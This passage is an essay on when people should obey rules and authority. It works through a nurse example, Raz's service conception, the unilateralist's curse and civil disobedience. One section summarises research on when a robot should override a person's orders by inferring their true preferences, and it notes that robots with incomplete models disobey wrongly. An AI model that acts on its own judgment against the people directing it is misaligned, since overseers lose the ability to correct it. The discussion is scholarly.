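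If the nurse is an act consequentialist and knows her own record, she would obey an ordinary directive even without a rule, because she can work out that disobeying has an expected value of (0.6 × 5) − (0.4 × 10) = −1. But few people keep a record of how often they were wrong to disobey, and a tired nurse may feel much surer than she should. Schauer thinks it can be reasonable for someone to decide in advance not to make such calculations, in case she underestimates her own chance of error. A rule also saves time and lets other people predict what she will do.

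Sometimes, though, she will have unusually good evidence that a particular directive is one of the 60. Her average record is then a poor guide to that case, and act and rule consequentialists may give her different advice.

### Hare, Sartorius and Hooker

R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they decide which principles are worth having and what to do when principles conflict. Hare thought critical thinking should be utilitarian. An "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no biases could use it for every decision, while a "prole" incapable of it would have to rely entirely on principles. Everyone else is somewhere in between. The nurse should do most of her critical thinking when she has time and nothing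 to gain, and rely on good habits during the night shift.

Hare applied utilitarian reasoning to political obligation in an essay published in 1976. He held that a moral judgment must apply to everyone in the same position. If a man says he may break a law requiring delousing, he must accept that others may break it too, even if he would be the one to catch typhus. Hare thought anyone who reasons this way will give equal weight to everybody's interests and will usually find good reasons to obey. Besides spreading lice, a man who breaks the law makes work for the police and may encourage others to break it.

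Rolf Sartorius tried to show that an act utilitarian can treat a rule as more than a rule of thumb. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, calls this the most convincing recent defense of act utilitarianism and outlines the argument. Suppose a community of act utilitarians knows that a certain kind of act usually does the most good, and that people who look for exceptions will make more mistakes than they avoid. They can then agree to turn the rule of thumb into a social norm and punish anyone who breaks it.

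The norm changes the consequences of each act. Suppose breaking it would otherwise have gained 5 units of utility. The violator now loses 4 through the penalty, and other people who have planned around the norm lose 3, so breaking it is worse than obeying by 2. An act utilitarian will therefore obey and remain an act utilitarian. Sartorius thought most ordinary rules of obligation worked like this.

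Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) is the best-known recent defense of rule consequentialism. Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. The burden of teaching the code counts against it. He imagines that about 90% of people accept the code, so it needs rules for dealing with the rest. People who live under a tyrant would therefore find it more useful than Berkeley's rule.

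Hooker's code also requires people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. This is much like the nurse's exception for grave and obvious harm, but what counts as a disaster is not always clear. A law that segregates buses may do fairly little harm on any one journey and enormous harm over fifty years. If only sudden catastrophes count, people may have to obey such laws. If every large loss counts, they must again estimate total outcomes. Hooker could limit the rule of obedience to reasonably just laws, but people would then have to judge which laws those are.

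### Rule worship and collapse

In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that a utilitarian who follows a rule despite knowing for certain that breaking it would do more good is guilty of "rule worship", because the only point of having the rule was to do good. William Godwin, an English radical of Paley's time, complained similarly in *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* that relying on general rules is sometimes necessary because people are imperfect, but is sometimes "the refuge of our indolence."

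One reply is that people hardly ever know this for certain. That explains why the nurse should follow the rule in ordinary cases, but not what she should do in Smart's case.

Hare could admit that breaking the rule would be right in that case. He could add that a person with good habits might be unable to bring herself to break it, and that the world is better off with people like her than with people who break rules whenever they feel certain. This view has the slightly awkward implication that someone can act wrongly because she has the best possible character.

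Hooker defends rule consequentialism because it fits people's considered moral beliefs better than its rivals do, including the belief that nobody should break a promise for a tiny gain. He doesn't think a rule consequentialist has to start from the aim of doing as much good as possible, so she can consistently keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. But this won't satisfy someone who adopted rules only because she wanted the best outcomes.

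David Lyons raised the opposite problem. Suppose the best simple rule is "obey", but disobeying would be better in a certain kind of case. Then "obey except in that kind of case" is a better rule. The rule needs another exception for each further kind of case in which disobeying would be better. The perfected rule will require exactly the same acts as act consequentialism, so a separate theory about rules seems pointless.

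Lyons's argument works if people follow the perfected rule without error. In the nurse's 100 ordinary cases, perfect compliance with "disobey only when it is better" would gain 300 units, but when she tries to follow that rule, she loses 100. Hooker avoids the collapse because he judges a code by what would happen if real people accepted it, including the mistakes they would make and the trouble of teaching it to them. A code with a thousand exceptions would be hard to teach, and people would often misapply it.

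Schauer thinks Lyons is "both correct and beside the point." If the person following a rule can rewrite it when she acts, it makes no difference whether she judges the rule or the act. But rules usually matter because one person makes them and another applies them.

### Is there a general duty to obey?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an apparent consensus that neither Hare nor Sartorius managed to give political obligation a utilitarian basis. Simmons argues against Sartorius that a social norm has no moral force of its own for an act utilitarian. It gives her a reason to obey only because disobeying will disappoint others or get her punished. When nobody is relying on her and the penalty is ineffective, that reason disappears, even in an excellent state with excellent laws.

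The same objection applies to Hare. A hermit with lice who never meets anyone cannot spread typhus, and if nobody knows about him, he sets no example and makes no work for the police. Hare can say that the hermit should still have been brought up to feel that he ought to obey. But if critical thinking shows that disobeying would do no harm in his case, the feeling is a useful habit rather than evidence of a duty.

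Simmons also thinks political obligation must tie people to their own country in particular. Utilitarian calculations may sometimes favor supporting another country's institutions instead, for example if those are better and need the help more. Rule utilitarianism would provide duties of the right strength, but Simmons agrees with Smart and Lyons that someone committed to doing the most good could not consistently follow its rules.

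This is a problem for utilitarians only if there is a general duty to obey. Simmons says that if most people have no political obligations, failing to produce any is not a flaw in a theory.

### The gap between authority and subject

Suppose a manager at the nurse's hospital wonders whether to let nurses leave a catheter in when the patient has no other usable vein. She expects them to use this exception ten times a year. In four cases they will be right and gain 5 units each time, and in six they will have missed a usable vein and will lose 10 units each time. The exception would produce a net loss of 40 units a year, so she leaves it out.

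Then the nurse gets a patient who clearly has nowhere else to put a catheter, as she and a colleague have both confirmed by examining the patient's arms with ultrasound. Removing the existing one would do more harm than good, even after she allows for every side effect. She is right to break the manager's rule in this case, even though the manager was right not to include an exception for it.

Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, considers the central problem of rules and law to be that people may have good reason to make a rule that requires something, and good reason not to do it when the time comes. Schauer calls a closely related idea the "asymmetry of authority." It can be reasonable for an authority to stop people from acting on their own judgment, even if it would be unreasonable for them to give up that judgment. The manager and the nurse may want the same things for patients, but they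 reach different answers because the manager is choosing one policy for many cases, and so should weigh Paley's general consequences, while the nurse is choosing what to do in one case.

The manager may even have good reason to discipline the nurse while agreeing that she did the right thing, since letting her off might encourage nurses with worse judgment to disobey. The manager's superiors might also have reason to punish the manager for letting the nurse off, even if that was the right decision.

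Philosophers and lawyers have tried several ways to close the gap. One is to write the nurse's comparison into the hospital's rule: replace the catheter after 96 hours unless breaking this rule would have the better total outcome, counting any damage to the rule itself. Alexander thinks this rule would be practically worthless, because nurses would decide as if there were no rule and make the mistakes the manager was trying to prevent.

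Schauer suggests treating rules as presumptions, which people should follow unless the reasons against them are especially strong. This narrows the gap between what a rule requires and what a person has reason to do, but doesn't close it. Suppose nurses may break a rule only when doing so is better by more than 10 units. They may then disobey in the drug overdose case, but if breaking the rule is better by only 6 units, the presumption requires obedience even though the nurse has reason to disobey.

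### Closing the gap with punishment

An authority can also change the subject's reasons by punishing disobedience. It might punish every violation, including those that turn out well. Schauer's example is the American rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence from trials, even when the search turned out to be for the best. He thinks that such penalties deter people effectively, but that most societies find it hard to punish someone whose judgment proved correct.

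He therefore considers a system that punishes disobedience severely if it turns out badly and not at all if it turns out well. In the nurse's ordinary cases, she should disobey if she is more than 67% sure she is right. If she also faces a penalty of 90 units for being wrong, she needs to be more than 95% sure. The penalty will prevent many mistakes, but it will also deter a nurse who is 90% sure, even though her disobedience would have an expected value of 3.5 units without the penalty.

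Alexander also worries that people who wrongly believe they are justified will expect to escape punishment, so there may still be too many bad violations. And punishing someone for an honest mistake can seem almost as unfair as punishing someone who was right. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, adds that a threat works only if officials are willing to carry it out, even against people whose violations may have been justified.

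The hospital could instead announce that it will discipline everyone who breaks the rule, but quietly tell managers to spare those who had good reason. Lawyers call this "acoustic separation", because the public hears one rule and the officials hear another. This policy has the same weakness as Sidgwick's secret morality, because once a few nurses have escaped punishment, the others will find out and the announcement will stop deterring them.

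Alexander doubts that a promise to obey can make a wrong act right. A man who promises to steal a dime doesn't acquire a duty to steal it, however many people he promises. Even if a promise did give the nurse some reason to follow the schedule, the gap would remain wherever her reasons for breaking it were stronger.

### Acting without reconsidering

In his theory of planning, the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people with limited time do better if they make plans and don't constantly reopen them. He holds that it can be rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, provided that the habit of not reconsidering serves a person well over time. If the nurse decided on Monday to follow the schedule, she can rationally replace a catheter on Thursday night without asking whether this one is an exception.

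Sherwin considers Bratman's theory the most promising of its kind, but she doesn't think it closes the gap. Once the nurse has thought about the patient and concluded that she should leave the catheter in, the theory no longer makes it rational to remove it. So it matters whether the nurse is allowed to avoid reconsidering.

Sherwin uses a story by the nineteenth-century mathematician W. K. Clifford to show what is wrong with ignoring evidence against following a rule. A shipowner doubts that his ship is seaworthy but talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea with its passengers, and it sinks. Clifford blamed him for stifling his doubts, even though he ended up sincerely believing that the ship was safe. Sherwin thinks a nurse who ignores strong evidence against following a rule can be criticized in a similar way. People cannot examine every fact, but they should respond when new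 evidence bears directly on something they already believe. In *The Rule of Rules* (2001), Alexander and Sherwin had already concluded that nobody can bridge the gap between rules and the morality behind them.

They are probably right that the gap never closes completely, but it may be smaller than it looks. The nurse's evidence includes her own record. She expected from the beginning that the schedule would sometimes seem wrong to her, and that she would be mistaken in 40% of those cases. When it seems wrong again on Thursday night, and she has no more evidence than usual, it is reasonable for her to conclude that she should probably obey, and the manager agrees. Her usual error rate doesn't apply to the patient with one usable vein, because two people have checked with ultrasound. If she leaves that catheter in, she can tell the manager and accept the penalty, as Berkeley recommended to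 subjects who refuse a wicked command.

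## When should the authority's judgment replace one's own?

Both the nurse and the hospital make mistakes about rules. Her belief that the 96-hour rule is bad and the infection-control committee's decision to adopt it are both evidence about the rule. Because they conflict, she has to work out which is the better evidence.

Suppose each of them has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether patients do better when nurses replace working catheters on a schedule. The nurse gets questions like this right 70% of the time and the committee gets them right 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. The chance that she is right and the committee is wrong is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance that she is wrong and the committee is right is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. They disagree in 0.38 of all cases, so when they disagree, the chance that she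 is right is

0.14 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 37%.

A nurse who is usually right is still probably wrong when she disagrees with a more accurate committee. If she is right 90% of the time and the committee 80%, and they err independently, her chance of being right when they disagree is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%. As long as neither answer looked more likely to begin with, the more accurate party is more likely to be right in any disagreement, even if the difference in accuracy is small.

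This can change G, the shortfall. G was 10 when the nurse saw an 80% chance of gaining 15 units and a 20% chance of losing 10. Suppose the 80% came only from her own reading of the research, and the committee is also right 80% of the time. Their disagreement leaves her with a 50% chance of being right, and G falls to (0.5 × 15) − (0.5 × 10) = 2.5. With a 20% chance of setting a bad example, S − B is 8, so open refusal, which was better than silent compliance by 2, is now worse by 5.5.

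She should make this correction only once. Her final figure is 80% if she had already lowered her confidence because the hospital disagreed, or if she got the figure from her record in earlier disagreements with it.

She should also find out whether the committee made a judgment at all. It may have reviewed the research last year, or someone may have copied the rule from an old manual in 1995 and nobody has looked at it since. If the rule was just copied, the committee has not seen the Seoul trial, and its general record of being right 80% of the time is little evidence that this rule is right.

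### Stakes, shared errors and bad aims

Whether to obey depends on the stakes as well as on who is more likely to be right. If the nurse has a 37% chance of being right, disobeying still has a positive expected value, apart from side effects, when the gain from being right is more than about 1.7 times the loss from being wrong. Suppose a doctor prescribes what looks to the nurse like ten times the normal dose of a drug. The doctor may know something she doesn't, but waiting ten minutes to call the pharmacist does little harm if the dose is correct and may save the patient if it isn't. The stakes can also favor obedience, as they did when each of the nurse's mistakes lost twice as much as a success gained.

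The odds themselves depend on why people make mistakes and on what the authority is trying to do.

| The nurse and the committee | Only she is right | Only the committee is right | Her chance of being right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is right 70% of the time and the committee 80%, independently | 14% | 24% | 37% |
| The same committee, but she is right 90% of the time | 18% | 8% | 69% |
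| 70% and 80%, but both are wrong together in 15% of cases | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 70%, with a committee that tries to help patients in only half its rules | 24.5% | 19.5% | 56% |
| 70%, with an authority that is right only 20% of the time | 56% | 6% | 90% |

In the third row, the nurse and the committee learned from the same textbook and repeat its errors. This makes the committee's disagreement stronger evidence against her judgment. When both make the same mistake they agree, so they disagree only when one of them errs alone, and the less accurate party does that more often. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. When the two agree, they are right only 81% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

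When authorities share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence against a dissenter. Suppose three hospitals, each right 80% of the time, independently study a yes-or-no question, and all disagree with a nurse who is right 90% of the time. Her chance of being right is 12%. If two of the hospitals copied the third, their agreement adds no evidence, and her chance is 69%.

The fourth row describes a committee that chooses half its rules to please a catheter supplier, and those rules are good for patients only half the time, by chance. The committee has the same experts as before, but its directives are now weaker evidence than the nurse's own opinion. The last row describes an authority whose aims are mostly bad. When a brutal government orders a village to hand over fugitives, its skill at choosing effective orders is no reason to think that obeying will do good. Anyone who defers to an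 authority because of its expertise should first check that it is using that expertise for something worthwhile.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based a theory of legitimate authority on a comparison of this kind. He called it the service conception because it treats authorities as existing to serve the people they direct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* quotes its central claim, the "normal justification thesis", from Raz's 1986 book. According to this thesis, one normally shows that a person has authority over someone else by showing that she would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she accepted that person's directives as binding than if she tried to follow those reasons directly.

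Raz did not assume that all these reasons are about outcomes, but a consequentialist who does can read the thesis as saying that people should accept the directives of whoever will lead them to better outcomes than their own judgment would.

Authority therefore varies with the person and the question. A government may have authority over most people about which drugs are safe, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its regulators. It may still have authority over her about taxes if she doesn't know how much she ought to pay. A soldier who can see only one corner of a battlefield may have reason to defer to an officer on tactics, but not on whether to shoot prisoners.

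Raz also held that a directive replaces the reasons it rests on. Suppose the committee weighed the risk of infection against the pain of extra needles and settled on 96 hours. If the nurse then weighs the infection risk, the pain and the rule, she counts the infection risk twice, because it is already part of the case for the rule. Raz thought she should act on the rule *instead* of the reasons behind it. Philosophers call such a directive "preemptive". It replaces only those reasons, so she doesn't have to finish changing the catheter if the ward catches fire.

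He concluded that if a subject does better overall by obeying a certain class of directives, she has a duty to obey all of them, including the mistaken ones. If she tries to pick out the mistakes using her own judgment, which is less reliable than the authority's, she will disobey many good directives along with the bad ones.

Robert Paul Wolff thought people have a duty to decide for themselves what is right. Raz's theory suggests that deciding for oneself can be irresponsible. If a nurse knows that patients suffer more when she works out every drug dose from first principles, but she insists on doing so, she puts her independence ahead of their health.

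Some directives settle what each person should do by setting a common rule, so it makes little sense to ask whether the authority or the individual is more accurate. A government can tell everyone to drive on the left without having found that the left is better, and a driver who thinks the right would have been a better choice should still keep left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this point to property and contracts. Many different sets of property rules would be fair, but people can treat one another fairly only if they all follow the same set.

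### Is being right enough to be in charge?

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Stephen Darwall (2011) argues that Raz has found a good reason to listen to someone but not a reason to think that person has authority. Better compliance, he says, is a reason "of the wrong kind". Similarly, if someone offers the nurse a thousand euros to believe that the earth is flat, she has a reason to want the belief, but the money is no evidence that it is true.

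Suppose her neighbor is a retired infection specialist, and she would treat her patients better if she followed his instructions about catheters. He seems to have authority over her under the normal justification thesis. But if he tells her to change a catheter and she doesn't, he has no right to discipline her, or even to complain that she disobeyed him. Darwall thinks authority involves a right to make demands and hold people to account for meeting them, and expertise does not provide that right. Raz himself wrote that exercising authority includes appealing to a duty to obey, so he can't easily dismiss this objection as relying on someone else's definition.

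Raz replied to Darwall in 2010. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) thinks the reply depends on two epistemic principles (principles about knowledge or justified belief), but does not try to settle whether the reply succeeds. Considerations about knowledge do deal with some cases, such as when the nurse can't tell whether her neighbor is an expert or a crank and so can't expect to do better by obeying him. But even if she has worked with him for twenty years and knows exactly how good he is, it still seems odd to say that he is in charge of her.

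In *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz (2010) also denies that being able to play a useful role is enough to give someone authority. He thinks philosophers should look at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent, and ask whether the practices that include those roles are justified. A cook should follow the head chef's instructions even when a better chef is dining in the restaurant, because restaurants have good reasons to put one person in charge of the kitchen, and the head chef holds that role.

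Hershovitz's earlier paper, *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argued that the normal justification thesis does not explain when a democratic government is legitimate. Suppose a panel of economists would set slightly better taxes than an elected parliament. Taxpayers might comply better with the reasons that apply to them by obeying the economists, but few people would conclude that the economists have a right to tax them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related worry that, on Raz's view, a government could be legitimate even if most of its subjects disagreed with its actions.

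Raz defended his account in *The Problem of Authority* and modified it by adding a second condition, that the matter must be one where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. A woman's mother might choose a better husband for her than she would, but that doesn't give the mother authority over whom she marries. This condition helps with private decisions but less with the economists, because taxpayers don't set their own tax rates under a parliament either.

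These objections are strong against claims about who has a right to give orders, but much weaker against the advice about whose judgment to trust. The nurse should take her neighbor's opinion seriously whether or not he has authority, and she can raise it with the committee. If she thinks the economists are right about taxes, she can vote for a party that agrees with them and pay what parliament demands in the meantime. A consequentialist can also accept Hershovitz's suggestion and judge kitchens and parliaments by how well they work compared with other ways of making decisions.

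### Is obvious error a workable exception?

A duty to obey a mistaken directive becomes hard to accept when the mistake is glaring. Raz responds mainly by allowing exceptions only in clear cases. Critics, including Heidi Hurd, reply that the subject can't know whether a case is an exception without examining the reasons she was supposed to set aside.

Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without checking the sum, even if the error is tiny. But a total that is off by thousands may look normal until someone adds the numbers again. The subject can therefore look for clear mistakes without redoing the authority's work.

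The 96-hour rule can produce mistakes like this. Suppose a patient's catheter reaches hour 96 at two in the afternoon, and he is going home at three and needs no more drugs through it. The nurse doesn't need to know anything about infection rates to see that replacing it would be pointless.

Quigley argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that such errors are routine even in the best states, because laws have to be general enough to work in practice. Raz allows for state errors by exempting subjects from authority in areas where they are experts. Quigley thinks this exemption is not fine-grained enough, since people can also identify mistakes outside their expertise. The case of the patient going home at three supports him, because the committee has never met that patient, even though it may be much better than the nurse at choosing a rule for a thousand patients.

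Whether the exception works depends on how well the subject can tell clear cases from ones that only feel clear. Suppose the nurse and the committee answer the same questions, and she is right 55% of the time on half of them and 85% on the other half, while the committee is right 80% of the time on both halves.

If she always follows the committee, she gets 80% of the questions right. If she follows her own judgment only on the questions she is good at, she gets 82.5% right. But if she mistakes more than one in five of her weak questions for strong ones, she does better by following the committee every time.

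So the exception can work for people who rarely raise false alarms. A nurse can test herself by asking whether a colleague who supports the 96-hour rule would also call this case a mistake. Almost anyone would say so about the patient going home at three. If only people who already disliked the rule find the error obvious, it probably isn't obvious.

### When the agent's picture leaves something out

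A directive can also look obviously mistaken because the agent doesn't know what it is for. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with a mathematical model of a person giving orders to a robot. Both want whatever the person values. The person knows what that is, but the robot has to work it out from the orders, some of which are mistakes.

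In the model, each possible action has features, and the person's preferences give each feature a weight. The value of an action is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Better orders are more likely than worse ones, and the probability of an order is proportional to

exp(value of the ordered action ÷ β),

where a higher β means more mistakes. Suppose black coffee is worth 10 to the owner and coffee with milk is worth 6. If β is 2, she orders black coffee 88% of the time and milk by mistake 12% of the time. If β is 10, she orders black coffee only 60% of the time.

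Suppose the robot knows that her favorite is worth 10 to her and the other 6, but starts with no idea which is which. With β at 2, each order shifts the odds by a factor of about 7.4 toward the drink she ordered. If she orders black coffee three times and then coffee with milk, the odds are about 55 to 1 that she prefers it black. The fourth order was probably a slip, and the robot can expect to please her more by bringing black coffee.

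Milli and colleagues define a robot's "autonomy advantage" as the average extra value it produces compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys repeats all of the person's mistakes, so its advantage is zero. They proved that if a robot has a correct model and chooses the best action given everything it has learned from the orders, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the person ever makes mistakes. People who make more mistakes leave more room for improvement, but their orders also reveal less about what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn.

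The result changes if the robot's model omits a relevant feature. Perhaps the owner ordered milk because the coffee was for a guest, and the robot's model doesn't include guests. The robot will still calculate odds of 55 to 1 and bring the wrong drink. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

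The researchers also suggested a way for a robot to notice that its model of a person's preferences is missing features. One version of their robot picks whichever preferences make the orders so far most likely. After a single order, it can nearly always find preferences that make that order the best choice, so if it often can't, its model is probably missing features. The researchers had the robot obey ten orders while it ran this check on each, and then keep obeying if too many orders failed. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

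The nurse can use the same test. If half the rules at a new hospital look senseless to her, she is more likely to be missing something than the hospital is to have made that many bad rules. She may have weighed needle sticks against phlebitis without considering bloodstream infections, which are too rare for her to have seen many on her own ward. Asking what a rule is for is an easy way to find a consideration she has missed.

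The case for obedience is stronger in the model than in many real cases, because the person giving orders in the model knows what is valuable and has no bad aims. The model also leaves out side effects, such as setting a bad example, and assumes that the person's preferences never change. A robot that assumed this about a real owner would treat the owner's change of mind as a mistake.

Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to other machines. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that refuses a request should give its reasons and, in some cases, let a person override it, because machines are sometimes wrong too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's AI models to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because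 they may have mistaken views or flawed values.

### Twenty people who can each defy an order

People sometimes have reason to defer to an authority that is no wiser than they are. Suppose a finance ministry orders twenty officials to keep quiet about a bank that is short of cash. The bank will recover if nobody panics, so a leak would do great harm. Each official wants what is best for the public but has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a leak would help. The chance that all twenty judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them leaks.

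Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If N people can each take a harmful step alone, and each wrongly favors it with probability p, the chance that someone takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. The twenty officials may be right on average, but the one most optimistic about leaking decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the winner pays too much because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

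An official who knows about the curse should ask how good a leak would be if she were the only one of the twenty who favored it. She will then want stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much stronger in a simple case where an act is as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors in estimating its value are about as large as the differences in value between acts. Someone deciding alone should act whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, or about 1 if four people can act.

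Few people could do this calculation on the spot, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules. The group could vote, or follow a law or custom that gives the decision to a particular person. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the unilateralist's curse, though groups are unlikely to adopt it. They summarize this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", which is close to Bentham's advice to obey punctually and censure freely.

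If one official with the same 5% error rate decides for all twenty, the chance of a harmful leak drops from 64% to 5%. But she might also block a leak that would have done good. If each official has a 95% chance of recognizing a good leak, one official deciding for the group will miss it 5% of the time, while twenty deciding separately will almost never all miss it. If good and harmful leaks are equally common, letting everyone decide separately is better only if missing a good leak is at least twelve times as bad as making a harmful one. That could be true if the ministry is hiding a plan to start a war.

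The curse is much weaker in many ordinary cases of disobedience. If twenty nurses can each leave a catheter in too long, one nurse's mistake affects one patient, not the whole hospital. If it takes eleven of the twenty officials to call an effective strike, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly favoring it, the chance of a mistaken strike is less than one in a billion. And if all twenty rely on the same report, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one makes a mistake may be close to 5%.

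The unilateralist's curse can also be a reason not to refuse an order. If an evacuation needs all twenty of its drivers, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to stay home, the evacuation has a 64% chance of failing. If all twenty are instead needed to take prisoners to be shot, any one of them can stop the killing by refusing, so it is better for more of them to judge the order for themselves.

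Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have discouraged Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the American war in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably didn't think he should leak them, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he could have imagined a vote that included the public as well as people with security clearances. This is reasonable, since the public had to pay for the war and fight in it, but it gives a would-be leaker considerable freedom to choose voters who agree with him.

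They also accept that the principle would do harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone, and that defying authority may have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper on an online forum, defends the view in its title. The historical record is hard to interpret because people are more likely to remember dissidents who turned out to be right than those who caused a small disaster.

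Fear of punishment can remove most of the unilateralist's curse. If only one in ten of the officials who favor a leak would dare to act, the chance of a harmful leak falls from 64% to about 10%. Fear also makes colleagues' silence weaker evidence. An official has strong evidence that she is wrong if nineteen others read the same documents, considered leaking them and decided against it on the merits, but she learns little about what they think if they stayed silent to avoid prison.

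## Is it better to obey an unjust law while working to change it, or to defy it openly?

In his 1849 essay, Thoreau listed three responses to an unjust law: obey it contentedly, obey it while trying to amend it, or break it at once. He thought most people obey while they try to persuade the majority, because they expect resistance to do more harm than the law does. He didn't deny that it might, but he said this would be "the fault of the government itself", since a government could listen to its critics instead of punishing them.

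This reply settles who is to blame but doesn't change the forecast. If the government will respond to a tax strike by sending troops who do 60 units of harm, the government is responsible for all 60, but that harm still belongs in S, like the shootings in the occupied village.

A threat may still be a weaker reason to obey than the threatened harm suggests. Governments don't carry out every threat, so a 30% chance of reprisals that would do 200 units of harm counts as 60 units. Giving in also does harm if it teaches officials that threats work. Perhaps it creates a 50% chance that they will use the same threat to protect another bad law, which would do 80 units of harm. Obedience then has an expected harm of 40 units that defiance avoids, so the threat favors obedience by only 20 units. The 40-unit reduction applies only if officials learn from what people do, and a sergeant with standing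 orders to shoot will shoot whether or not the last crowd went home.

Thoreau stopped weighing good against harm when a law "requires you to be the agent of injustice to another," and wanted people to break such a law. A consequentialist will often agree, because someone who refuses to return a fugitive slave may save the fugitive. If a deputy will return the fugitive anyway, the consequentialist needs some other benefit to justify the refusal.

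Thoreau wrote that if one honest man in Massachusetts openly withdrew his support from the government and went to jail for it, this would be the abolition of slavery in America. He spent a night in jail for not paying his poll tax, until somebody paid it for him, but slavery lasted until 1865 and ended only after a war. His complaint that legal remedies "take too much time, and a man's life will be gone" is more convincing, because the time they take is often the most important factor in comparing the outcomes of obedience and defiance.

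### How long the law will last

Imagine an unjust law that does 100 units of harm a year. Campaigners who obey it can get it repealed in 6 years, after it has done 600 units of harm. Open defiance gets it repealed in 2 years if it works, but if it fails, the backlash delays repeal until year 8. Either way, defiance adds 60 units of harm through arrests, injuries and disorder. If p is the probability that defiance works, its expected harm is

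p × (200 + 60) + (1 − p) × (800 + 60) = 860 − 600p.

This is less than 600 when p is above about 43%, so defiance can be the better choice even when it will probably fail, because success saves four years and failure loses only two.

The chance of success that defiance needs to be the better choice depends heavily on how long repeal would take if everyone obeyed. If that is T years, and failed defiance still adds two years, defiance is better when its chance of success, p, is more than 2.6 ÷ T.

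| Years to repeal if campaigners obey | Chance of success above which defiance is better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 87% |
| 6 | 43% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 13% |

Two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether to obey an unjust law or openly defy it because one expects repeal in 3 years and the other in 20.

Consequentialists should count the years until officials stop enforcing the law, which may be long after reformers have had it overturned. *A Duty to Resist* (Delmas, 2018) describes such a case. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against segregation in interstate travel in 1946, but southern authorities ignored the ruling for fifteen years. On May 4, 1961, thirteen Black and white activists, the first Freedom Riders, set out from Washington by bus to break the local segregation rules. Martin Luther King Jr. refused to support them because he expected violence to stop them before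 they reached Alabama. In Alabama, Klansmen firebombed one bus and beat the passengers on the other. By the end of the summer, Mississippi was holding more than 300 activists in its state penitentiary. But on November 1, the federal commission in charge of interstate transport began to enforce the Court's ruling.

Defiance may also help the law's victims before anyone repeals it. If it spares them 15 units of harm a year for as long as the law lasts, the tipping point in the original example falls from 43% to 27%. If it spares them 30 units a year, the tipping point is about 5%, and at anything over 32.5 units defiance is better even with no chance of repeal. Most of this relief belongs in G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of people who hug trees to delay logging and so protect a forest for longer. Sit-ins at segregated lunch counters provided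 much less relief of this kind, since the protesters were usually arrested rather than served, so a consequentialist would have to justify the sit-ins mainly by their effect on the law.

### Albany, July 1962

King faced the choice between obeying and defying a court order twice in nine months, and he chose differently each time.

In Albany, Georgia, a coalition called the Albany Movement was protesting segregation throughout the city. King recalls in *The Albany Movement* that after mass arrests in December 1961, local merchants pressed the city into an agreement, which the city then broke. The protests resumed in July. City officials went to a federal judge, J. Robert Elliott, who temporarily barred King and other leaders from demonstrating. According to the Civil Rights Digital Library, King considered the order unjust and said the leaders would appeal.

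King and his colleagues obeyed the Albany injunction while seeking to have a higher court dissolve it. In *Press Conference Regarding Albany Injunction*, King (1962) explained that federal judges had given the country more consistent leadership on civil rights than any other branch of government, and that he and his colleagues would comply out of respect for that leadership. Titus (2019) suggests that King may also have hoped to rescue some kind of victory in Albany through the federal courts.

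King also had to be careful because the movement depended on federal officials to make southern states obey rulings against segregation. The King Institute quotes Attorney General Robert Kennedy's warning that people who defy the courts "challenge the foundations of our society." It would have been hard for King to ask Kennedy to enforce desegregation rulings while breaking a court order he opposed.

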